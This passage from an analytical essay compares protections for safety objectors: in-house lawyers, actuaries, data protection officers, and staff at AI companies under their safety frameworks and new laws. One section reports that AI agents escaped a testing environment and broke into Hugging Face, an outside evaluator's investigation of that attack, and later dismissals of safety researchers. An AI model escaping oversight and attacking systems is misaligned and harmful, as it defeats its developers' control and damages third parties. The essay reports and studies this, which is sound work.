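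The worry about candor is more serious, since an executive who fears a lawsuit may stop asking the company's lawyers whether a shipment is legal. But executives in Illinois already had a reason to keep quiet, because their lawyers had to report deadly plans.

Balla was also Gambro's manager of regulatory affairs, a job his predecessor had held without being a lawyer. Balla argued that he had objected in that role and should have an ordinary employee's rights, but the court found his two jobs too intertwined to separate. If Gambro had fired the predecessor for the same objection, the predecessor could probably have sued. Because he was a lawyer, Balla therefore had a stricter duty than his colleagues and lacked a protection they had.

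Illinois has kept this position. In 1998, in *Jacobson v. Knepper & Moga*, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a lawyer also had no claim against the law firm that fired him after he repeatedly objected that it filed debt cases in the wrong courts. Courts elsewhere have disagreed. The Association of Corporate Counsel notes that in 1997 a federal appeals court declined to follow Balla's case and let an in-house lawyer sue over retaliation and sex discrimination.

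### Eight million dollars for a fired general counsel

Sanford Wadler, general counsel of the laboratory supplier Bio-Rad, did much better. In February 2013 he sent the board's audit committee a memo about the company's business in China, where he believed employees had violated the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, an American law against bribing foreign officials and keeping false accounts. He had not discussed this with senior management first, because he thought some of them must have known. The committee let him hire outside lawyers to investigate. On June 4 the lawyers reported finding no evidence of a violation in China, and three days later the chief executive fired Wadler.

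Judge Bennett (2019), in *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories*, recounts these facts in the light most favorable to Wadler, as an appeals court must after a jury verdict. Bio-Rad claimed that Wadler performed badly, got on poorly with management and wrote the memo to protect his job. The jury believed Wadler and awarded him about $11 million. According to Willkie (2019), about $8 million of this survived the appeal. That part of the award rested on California's public policy.

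Wadler had to show only that he reasonably believed someone had paid a bribe, not that anyone had. The same principle would suit safety judgments well, because experts who are protected only when they are right will object only in the most obvious cases.

The parts of the verdict that did not survive appeal are more worrying. The Dodd-Frank Act awards whistleblowers double their lost pay, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it doesn't cover people who report only inside their company. The SEC's procedure for lawyers keeps reports inside the company until the last step, which is optional. Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports, but only about certain kinds of wrongdoing, mostly fraud and breaches of the SEC's own rules. The appeals court held that the anti-bribery statute was not one of those rules and sent that claim back to the trial court. The lawyer's duty to report covers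 a wider range of violations than the protection does, so a lawyer could be fired for a report that one section of Sarbanes-Oxley led the SEC to require but another section doesn't protect.

In the earlier model, the prospect of a lawsuit lowers the cost of refusing, as a better chance of finding another job does. Signing cost the heater engineer $120,000 and refusing cost $150,000. If the engineer expected to recover half of that $150,000 in court, refusing would cost only $75,000, and the engineer would refuse to sign. But the engineer would have to account for the chance of losing and the wait. The appeals court ruled on Wadler's case more than five years after he was fired.

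### The actuary who was also the boss

An actuary estimates how much an insurer will have to pay out, often decades from now, and how much it needs to hold in the meantime. Customers and most directors can't check these estimates, so British law required life insurers to have an appointed actuary, who certified the company's reserves to the regulator. The government's statement on the scandal at the insurer Equitable Life, in Hansard (2004), says the actuary also had to keep the board informed and monitor what policyholders could reasonably expect. The Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Equitable Life* (2008) describes the appointed actuary as a "whistle-blower" at the center of the system.

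Equitable Life, the world's oldest mutual life insurer, had sold pensions with a guaranteed minimum rate for turning savings into yearly income. In the 1990s market rates fell below many of the guaranteed ones, and Equitable responded by reducing the final bonus of customers who used their guarantee. The Equitable Life Inquiry's *Annuity Guarantees* reproduces an example that management gave to directors. A customer has £100,000, including a final bonus of £20,000, and a guaranteed rate of 10%. The full sum would buy a yearly income of £9,000 at a market rate of 9%, or £10,000 at the guaranteed rate. Equitable cut the bonus to £10,000, so the customer had £90,000 at 10% and got £9,000 either way. The guarantee would increase the customer's income only if the market rate fell below 8%.

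In July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that this was unlawful. *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* (Penrose, 2004) puts the resulting liability at £1.5 billion. Equitable closed to new business in December 2000 and cut the value of its policies the following summer.

Roy Ranson became Equitable's appointed actuary in 1982 and was also its chief executive from 1991 to 1997. In 1993 a junior actuary, Andrew Soundy, warned him in writing that people might think the company's approach underhand, and suggested alternatives. Ranson and another senior actuary, Chris Headdon, met Soundy but didn't change course. If different people had held Ranson's two posts, Soundy could have taken a complaint about one to the other.

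Lord Penrose, the judge who led the inquiry, found that Ranson had not told the board about the risks in how he managed the business. The outside directors depended so completely on Ranson for actuarial information that they could hardly influence this part of the business. According to Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *Findings of fact*, government regulators approved Ranson as chief executive without making him give up the actuary's post, and for six years they didn't consider using their powers to remove him from the double role. They relied on the appointed actuary to warn them about management, which in effect meant relying on Ranson to report on his own conduct.

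The double role doesn't explain everything. The decisions that Ranson kept from the board went back to 1983, eight years before he became chief executive. Headdon, the appointed actuary by 1998, defended the same policy and expected the actuarial staff to support it without question. Penrose also thought that a company with £32 billion should have survived the guarantees, and that years of excessive bonuses had weakened it. The Independent reported in *Penrose report 'deeply flawed', blasts former Equitable chief* that Ranson attacked Penrose's findings and methods. Collins, Dewing and Russell argue in *Between Maxwell and Micawber* that the inquiry's account relies on characters and a plot like any other story, so there is reason to be a little careful with its portrait of one dominant man.

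The Equitable case also challenges the view that experts simply need more freedom. Penrose complained that actuaries had resisted detailed rules and that "the individual judgment of the appointed actuary prevailed". This was professional control with little checking by peers, which is close to what Freidson criticized in medicine in 1970.

### What changed for actuaries

The reforms after Equitable protected actuaries but also restricted them. The regulator moved the main decisions about with-profits funds, which share investment gains among policyholders, from the appointed actuary to the board. *Morris review puts actuaries under the microscope*, in Professional Adviser, describes the wide review of the profession that the Treasury ordered. The Financial Reporting Council, which isn't an actuaries' association, now sets some of the standards for actuaries.

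The Financial Conduct Authority's *SUP 4 Actuaries* requires an insurer to take reasonable steps to ensure that its actuary is not also its chair or chief executive. The actuary who advises on with-profits funds may not sit on the board. The insurer must give this second actuary enough time, staff and data, and share its business plans without being asked. It must also deal with conflicts that arise from reporting lines or pay, and let the actuary present advice directly to the board.

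None of this stops an insurer from firing its actuary. But an actuary who leaves early, willingly or not, must notify the regulator without delay, and must either pass on anything about the departure that the regulator ought to know or state that there is nothing. This rule is useful because it makes silence difficult. An insurer that offered an actuary money to leave quietly would be asking them to make a false statement to the regulator. Actuaries still in the job also have to report certain matters, and a report made in good faith doesn't breach their duties to the company.

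The rules on pay are weaker. Profit-related pay and share options count as a conflict only if they are out of proportion to what colleagues of similar seniority receive. An actuary can therefore gain from optimistic estimates, as long as those colleagues gain similarly.

Discipline may also come too late to affect a person's career. *Former Equitable CEO escapes action*, from Accountancy Age, reports that a watchdog chose not to investigate Ranson because he was 73, retired and unlikely to work in the City of London again. A pension promise can take 30 years to go wrong, and the person who approved it may have retired by then.

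### Data protection officers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer. These organizations include public authorities and companies whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. Under Article 39, the officer advises the organization, monitors whether it obeys the law, and is the contact for the national data protection authority.

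Article 38 of the GDPR requires an organization to involve its data protection officer in good time in everything concerning personal data, and to provide the necessary resources and access. The organization may not instruct the officer on how to perform the officer's tasks, or dismiss or penalize the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and can have other duties only if they don't create a conflict of interest. The European Commission proposed broad changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but none to Articles 38 or 39.

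This is probably the most complete protection of the three, at least in writing. A ban on penalties covers a vindictive performance review as well as a dismissal. But the officer only gives advice. Suppose the heater company sells a heater that records when people are at home, and the company wants to sell those records to burglar-alarm firms. The officer can tell the chief executive that this is illegal, but the chief executive can sell them anyway, and the GDPR doesn't oblige the officer to report it.

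The ban on dismissal also doesn't cover dismissals for other reasons. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, who also led its legal team, and said it was outsourcing both functions. If that was the true reason, Article 38 didn't forbid the dismissal. German law did, because employers there need a serious cause to dismiss an officer they are legally required to appoint, and German courts had held that this reorganization wasn't one. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in June 2022 that a country may add this protection, as long as employers can still remove an officer who is unqualified or doesn't do the job properly.

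The EU minimum and the German rule differ mainly in who has to prove what. Under the EU minimum, a data protection officer has to show that a reorganization was a pretext, which is about as hard as proving why one engineer ranked low in a round of layoffs. The German rule requires the employer to show a serious cause for dismissal.

The Court considered conflicts of interest in February 2023, in a case about X-FAB Dresden, another German company. Its data protection officer also chaired the works council, the elected body that represents employees. The company removed the officer from the data protection post after the state's data protection authority asked it to. The Court ruled that a conflict exists if the officer's other job involves deciding why and how the organization processes personal data. It left the German courts to apply this test, and the Federal Labor Court later found that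 one person generally can't hold both posts. By the same logic, Ranson couldn't have held both of his posts, since he was certifying the results of his own decisions. The X-FAB case also shows a drawback of secure tenure, which makes it hard to remove officers with conflicts of interest as well as honest ones.

In 2023, data protection authorities across Europe investigated the position of data protection officers, and the European Data Protection Board published the results in its *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024). Most officers said they had the necessary skills, received training and could act independently, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024). But the authorities also found that some officers had too few resources, had other duties that conflicted with the role, or did not report to top management as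 the law requires. Some organizations that needed an officer had not appointed one.

These are mostly people's descriptions of their own situation, and a data protection officer who also runs the IT department may sincerely feel independent when checking it. Inside Privacy's *EDPB 2023 Coordinated Enforcement Framework on DPOs* adds that each authority sent the questionnaire to a selection of organizations, and that some authorities changed the wording slightly. The survey is good evidence that these problems exist, but it can't show how common they are across Europe.

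### What makes a post more than a title

A company can quickly appoint a chief ethics officer, but whether the appointment matters depends largely on five features. In-house lawyers, actuaries and data protection officers have these features to different degrees.

| | In-house lawyer (US) | With-profits actuary (UK) | Data protection officer (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive duties | Not required | No board seat or conflicting job | No conflicting job |
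| Resources | Not specified | Company must provide them | Company must provide them |
| Access to the top | Audit committee or board | Board, on request | Highest level of management |
| Secure tenure | None, though some states allow lawsuits | None, but the regulator hears of every early departure | No dismissal for doing the job |
| Someone outside | May tell the SEC | Must report certain matters | Contact for the authority |

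None of the posts is fully exclusive. The rules for actuaries and data protection officers forbid conflicting duties but don't limit the number of other duties. A data protection officer who also manages the company's buildings and car fleet may have no conflict of interest but still have no time for data protection. People in these posts also need resources, as did the engineers who couldn't get pictures of Columbia's wing.

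Access to a company's leaders can be dangerous for someone whose job isn't protected. Wadler's memo reached the audit committee, which rightly ordered an investigation. But the committee's chairman told the chief executive about the memo 12 days after Wadler delivered it. Two days later, the chief executive told the head of human resources that he might want to put Wadler on leave. Job protection without access is no better for safety, since a company can keep an officer for 20 years without ever reading the officer's reports.

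A duty to report to a regulator protects an expert better than permission to do so. If a lawyer is allowed to tell the SEC and does, colleagues can resent the choice as disloyal, but an actuary who is required to tell the regulator can truthfully say there was no choice. The actuary can also bring up this duty earlier, in a meeting where nobody wants the regulator involved. The duty is worth much less if the regulator doesn't act, as Equitable's policyholders found.

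Even an expert with all five features usually can't block a decision. The actuary advises the board and the data protection officer advises management, but the board and management can go ahead against that advice. The heater engineer would have more power if shipping were a reserved decision, but the head of product would then have more reason to want a different engineer, so secure tenure would matter even more.

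## Who decides on safety inside AI companies, and what protects them?

An AI company faces a choice like the heater decision whenever it finishes a new model. Its testers try to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or escape its developers' control. They rarely get a clear answer, and a rival may be about to release something better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses such dangers and who decides what to do about them.

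### From a test result to a release

At OpenAI, the procedure comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company last rewrote in April 2025. It has four steps:

1. Staff test how dangerous the model's abilities are and how well its safeguards work, and write a report on each.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews both reports, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to release the model.
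3. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

The chief executive or a designee is responsible for the third step. According to OpenAI (2025), the board committee can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns. The advisory group has much less power because OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, whereas a NASA program manager needs the technical authorities' agreement.

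Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Under the version it adopted in 2024, staff wrote a report on a model's capabilities, which colleagues could criticize. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision, and had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust is a group of outsiders who own no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

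The Responsible Scaling Officer had more formal power than safety staff at the other two companies. But Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, so one of the people approving a model had also helped to build it. British insurers cannot appoint their chief executive as their actuary, for a similar reason.

In 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* introduced regular risk reports. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, these reports cover both overall risk and marginal risk, and give the company's reasons for continuing. Marginal risk is the danger that one company's model adds when similar models already exist. A company can reasonably argue that its model adds little danger if other companies' models already pose the same danger, but every company can make this argument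 about the others. This may be why Anthropic needs the approval of both its board and the Trust when it relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a model's risks are low enough. If a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, Google may make it generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The bodies Google has named for such reviews include two councils at Google DeepMind, one of them specifically for the safety of very advanced AI.

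| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Technical staff | Technical staff | Technical staff |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers | Not specified |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 version) | A corporate governance body |
| Who can overrule | Board committee | Board, jointly with the Trust in marginal-risk cases | Not specified |
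| Rules for people with concerns | Policy on raising concerns | Anonymous reports and a ban on retaliation (2024 version) | None in the framework |

None of the three companies reserves the release decision for its safety staff. OpenAI could release a model over the objections of every safety researcher it employs if the chief executive approved and the board committee didn't step in. Unlike the heater company, which has to find an engineer who will sign, OpenAI doesn't need a researcher's signature.

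One argument for this arrangement is that safety researchers have no special right to decide how much danger the public should bear in exchange for a better model. But a chief executive has no such right either, and has a large financial interest in one of the answers.

The board committees partly make up for this, because outside directors' careers don't depend on a successful release, but these directors still need employees to tell them what is happening. When a manager summarizes 200 pages of test results, a director without a technical background may rely on that manager as much as Equitable Life's directors relied on their actuary.

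The rules on dissent are also less extensive than NASA's. OpenAI's staff can report suspected breaches of the framework under a separate policy that forbids retaliation. Anthropic's 2024 version let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to directors if the complaint concerned that officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses, which bar people from criticizing a company, to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. But these rules are mainly for people who think the company broke its own policy. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous even though everyone followed the policy can complain, but has no right of appeal like a NASA engineer's.

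### Ethics staff before the current disputes

Technology companies employed people to raise uncomfortable questions long before they had frontier safety teams. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied the "ethics owners" whom Silicon Valley companies had made responsible for handling ethical problems. These employees had to make ethics fit what their companies already believed in, including technical solutions, individual talent and the market.

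In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into AI products. These employees struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches, and their results were hard to express in the metrics their companies rewarded. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a problem therefore became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalized backgrounds. This could happen without any manager intending it, because an employee who delays a launch over a harm that nobody can measure will look unproductive at the end of the year.

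Until 2024, OpenAI also threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they didn't sign a non-disparagement agreement. The threat was in their exit documents, and OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection from retaliation. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements that kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Their requests included an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.

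### The researchers OpenAI fired

A dispute two years later centered on contact with an independent organization. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, to investigate. METR worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, and published a detailed report in late August.

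About a month later, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation of the attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Balesni was also working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI models. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

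Korbak and Balesni both had a strong reference group outside OpenAI. In 2025, before joining the company, they led researchers from several companies and institutes in writing a paper that urged developers to keep AI models' written reasoning readable enough to monitor. Gouldner called employees with this outside orientation "cosmopolitans". They are useful to a company that needs outsiders to trust its safety work, but the company also worries that they will reveal its secrets.

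The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. A week later the three researchers published a four-page letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a blog post that relays TechCrunch's reporting, lists the addressees as the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. The first two oversee releases and advise on them.

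The three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information, and denied wrongdoing in their communications with METR. They wrote that abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They asked the company to keep its models open to monitoring, honor its promise to place outside safety evaluators inside the company, and let its safety researchers talk openly with external ones. They also worried that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR.

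Each of them gave a different account of what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied in public that "talking to METR was my job".
- Balesni said the company told him it had lost trust in him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He denied sharing its intellectual property, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before passing them on.
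- Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work, and that its IT staff hadn't removed it when she asked.

OpenAI said on October 9 that it had parted ways with three safety researchers "after a thorough investigation" that found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

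In a statement to NPR, OpenAI said that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns.

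### What nobody outside can check

OpenAI hasn't disclosed what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has good reason to fire someone who gives away the details of a valuable training technique, even to a respected nonprofit, but much less reason to fire someone who merely gave an investigator a franker answer than management wanted.

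The two sides may agree about some of what happened. Suppose Korbak sent METR a document that he thought the investigation needed, and a manager thought he should have asked first. OpenAI could then say that it fired him over how he handled information, he could say that it fired him for talking to METR, and both would be telling the truth. The important questions would be what the rules for talking to METR were and whether OpenAI had applied them equally to people who brought better news.

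A jury eventually saw the evidence in Sanford Wadler's dispute with Bio-Rad. In this case, the public has only social media posts, a memo and a few statements to reporters, all from people with an interest in the outcome.

OpenAI's silence may protect the privacy of the people it fired, or its own legal position, but it also leaves the remaining staff unsure which conversations could get them fired. Employees who have heard only rumors will probably avoid outside evaluators altogether. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing its rules for contact with evaluators, without saying anything about the three individuals. Employees could then follow the rules and still speak freely about everything else.

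OpenAI had a similar dispute earlier in 2026, when it fired a top safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO, an American radio station, the company said she had discriminated against a male coworker, which she called "absolutely false". Neither case proves retaliation, but when an employer alone investigates, decides and explains a dismissal, outsiders can't tell an honest reason from a pretext.

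### Evaluators who work by invitation

The dispute also matters for third-party evaluators, the outside organizations that test an AI company's models or review its safety practices. They could give safety staff an outsider who knows enough to understand an objection, as Boeing's unit members have in the FAA.

OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine internal records about the Hugging Face attack, and their report revealed how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. Evaluators can learn much more from such records than they usually do from testing a finished model, because records can show what a company knew and when. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in expanding evaluators' access, and after the dismissals the company said it still intended to.

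But the company still decides whether to give access. The report describes its own investigation as "brief", and many people in AI safety have asked for more access at every company. METR has said that it doesn't take payment for its evaluations, which removes one of the two pressures that corrupted Gujarat's auditors. The other remains, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR back. METR declined to comment to NPR on the firings. It could have had many reasons, but an organization that needs OpenAI's permission to see the company's records is badly placed to criticize how the company treats its staff.

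Outside evaluators also depend on employees such as Korbak to explain odd log entries and mention files missing from the records they were given. If the company punishes employees for doing that, or employees merely believe it does, evaluators may keep all of their formal access but learn much less from it.

### A thousand signatures

More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had already signed an open letter in July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. They called for "pacing", meaning slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work can catch up. According to the fired researchers' letter, Wang coined the term.

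Numbers help because a company can fire one researcher and replace them within a month, but it can't do that to a large part of its staff. Worried employees can also see from a letter with many names that the worry is common, which they may not discover if everyone is careful in meetings. Because the signers came from competing companies, they could ask for something that is hard for any one company to do alone.

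The letter still falls well short of professional control. The signers asked their employers to slow down but did not refuse to do a particular kind of work, as the emergency clinicians in Eugene did when they jointly refused to work for ApolloMD. Boeing's engineers have a union that can file charges when managers punish a member. The AI staff have no body that could file charges for Wang or her colleagues, pay for their lawyers or investigate whether they had behaved badly.

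An occupational body would also have to state what its members should refuse. "Slow down until safety catches up" leaves each signer to decide whether next month's model is too soon, so people who agree with the statement can still disagree about a particular release. The heater engineers' written limit on sticking valves did not leave the decision to each engineer.

### The law in California and New York

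Most American employers can dismiss people for any reason that isn't specifically illegal, so a safety researcher's protection depends on exceptions to that rule. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, created one for AI with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state.

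The act's whistleblower section covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors every quarter.

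The rules on proof also favor employees. An employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. The German rule for data protection officers similarly requires the company to justify a suspicious dismissal.

However, the law protects only reports about catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A researcher who finds that a chatbot sometimes encourages a suicidal teenager would have to rely on other laws for protection.

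The law also lists who may receive a protected report, including California's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not outside evaluators. Even if Korbak and Balesni had warned METR about a catastrophic danger, this section would probably not have protected the warning, though it would have protected the same warning to the attorney general. This gap is odd because METR is more likely than the attorney general's office to know whether they were right.

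New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties on transparency and incidents but has no whistleblower section. Employees there depend on the state's general labor law, which protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety and isn't limited to safety staff.

Such laws lower the chance of punishment, but AI researchers may have unusually large sums at stake. Suppose, using invented numbers in the earlier model, that a researcher has $2 million in shares that the company hasn't yet handed over, and could recover three-quarters of the loss at a competitor. Punishment would then cost $500,000. The researcher has no license to lose, so if conscience is worth $20,000, as it was for the heater engineer, the researcher objects only when the chance of punishment is below 4%. If conscience is worth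 $200,000, the threshold is 40%. The second figure may well be more realistic, because many people entered AI safety out of fear of what AI might do. But the higher threshold comes from how much the researchers care, so a company that relies on it has done little to protect them.

### Europe, Congress and Britain

Since August 2026, the European whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects people from retaliation if they report with reasonable grounds, either inside the organization or to the authorities. If the employer then harms someone who reported, a court presumes the report was the reason unless the employer proves otherwise. A researcher in Paris or Dublin could use these protections, but one dismissed in San Francisco would probably have trouble doing so.

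The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer than anything in American law to protecting safety judgments themselves. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. Under its safety chapter, they are expected to assign responsibility for serious risks and give the people responsible adequate resources. The chapter's signs of a healthy risk culture include staff with enough independence to assess risk without bias, open challenges to decisions, and no retaliation against workers who take concerns to the authorities. But "enough independence" is vague, and a company could satisfy it on paper without changing who sets the researchers' bonuses.

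Senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law related to AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. Reports made inside the company would count, as Wadler's did not under the Dodd-Frank Act. Workers could get their jobs back with double back pay, and employers couldn't make them sign these rights away. IFP, a Washington think tank, has also urged Congress to protect whistleblowers by law, as part of a package of measures on AI systems that do AI research.

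Britain's AI Security Institute has strong technical expertise but no statutory power, and companies work with it voluntarily. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that regulators can't test AI systems before release or block those with unacceptable risks (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee wants an independent oversight body that could impose sanctions and would be the central place to raise concerns about AI. British workers have had a general right to report dangers to health and safety since 1998, but no British authority could act on a safety researcher's report in time to stop a release.

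### The White House accord and its auditors

The American government has chosen promises over new rules. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

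1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. A committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, although the signers left open turning it into law later.

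According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed in December that each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. They have set no deadline for auditors to complete any work.

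The accord does not require the internal teams to be independent. The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) uses "independent" for the auditor and the board committee, but only requires a company to "empower an internal team". The December commitments don't specify who sets the team's pay, who can dismiss its members or whether it can delay a release. A company could meet the first deadline by moving six safety researchers to a new group that reports to the executive responsible for launches.

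The team does gain a route to the board committee. A regular meeting with directors might have shortened the dispute over Boeing's network analysis, though Wadler had access to directors and still lost his job.

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't settle who is qualified to audit an AI company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could review controls it had helped design, or agree to a scope so narrow that it leaves out the worst risks. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of audit and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the objection is sound. In Gujarat, degrees and certificates didn't keep auditors honest when the plants they audited chose and paid them.

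The AI companies will choose and pay their auditors as well. They have less reason than a textile plant to want a false report, since a hidden fault in a model could cause them enormous harm, but they also stand to lose more from each delay. The accord doesn't provide for anyone to repeat the auditor's tests, and it lets a company that dislikes its auditor's first report hire a different auditor for the second.

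## Could AI safety work become a profession in Freidson's sense?

AI safety staff have no license to lose and no professional body to defend them. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025), by a law professor at Fordham University, proposes both for everyone who builds commercial AI, including people who don't work on safety.

Chinmayi Sharma starts with the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out during the Covid pandemic to diagnose patients or predict how they would fare. One review of 62 such tools found none fit for clinical use, though hospitals were already using some tools of this kind. Sharma blames engineers who either don't know how to build better systems or have orders not to. Training and exams might help those who don't know how, but most of the interesting parts of Sharma's plan deal with those who have orders not to.

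### Sharma's plan

A federal licensing board of engineers and laypeople would first define AI engineering. Sharma is sure it includes training a model but leaves open whether it includes testing one, so safety testers might not belong to the profession. Academic research and open-source work would stay unlicensed, just as a doctor who studies a new treatment in a laboratory isn't practicing medicine.

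Engineers would need standardized training and proof of competence to get a license. Universities already teach fairly similar AI courses, but very few degrees require any study of safety, security or ethics, and Sharma would make these subjects compulsory. The profession would also write detailed technical and ethical standards. Her example is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years drafting it, testing it in the field and opening it to public criticism. She finds the existing codes for AI thin by comparison.

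Colleagues or members of the public could report a careless engineer, and the board could order retraining, impose a fine or take away the license. For large teams, Sharma borrows a principle from civil engineering. In 1981 a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. The main engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part of the work. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held instead that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. An AI engineer who gave a model final approval would likewise be responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests.

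Injured people could sue engineers for malpractice, but courts would judge them by what competent colleagues customarily do. This standard would protect careful engineers from an angry jury. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give managers a financial reason not to order anything reckless.

The stated aim is to transfer control over information and system design from companies to engineers. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if the resulting care would be malpractice. Similarly, if the profession decided that nobody should release highly capable models for anyone to download, Meta couldn't order its engineers to release one. Engineers could also cite professional standards when they shared safety problems with people at other companies. If such standards had existed, the dispute over the three researchers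 OpenAI fired would at least have started from a published account of what they were allowed to share.

### Refusing without resigning

Sharma took the argument further in an October 2026 interview for *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (Gosier, 2026). If AI engineering were a profession, she said, engineers could object to an order on the grounds that it conflicted with professional safety norms, without having to resign. An association would set those norms, and would investigate and protect its members. Engineers would also be loyal to something outside their employer, which amounts to having another reference group.

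But the company could still fire an engineer who refused to resign. Roger Balla had a license, a professional duty and good reason to stop a shipment of faulty blood filters, but his employer fired him and he lost his lawsuit.

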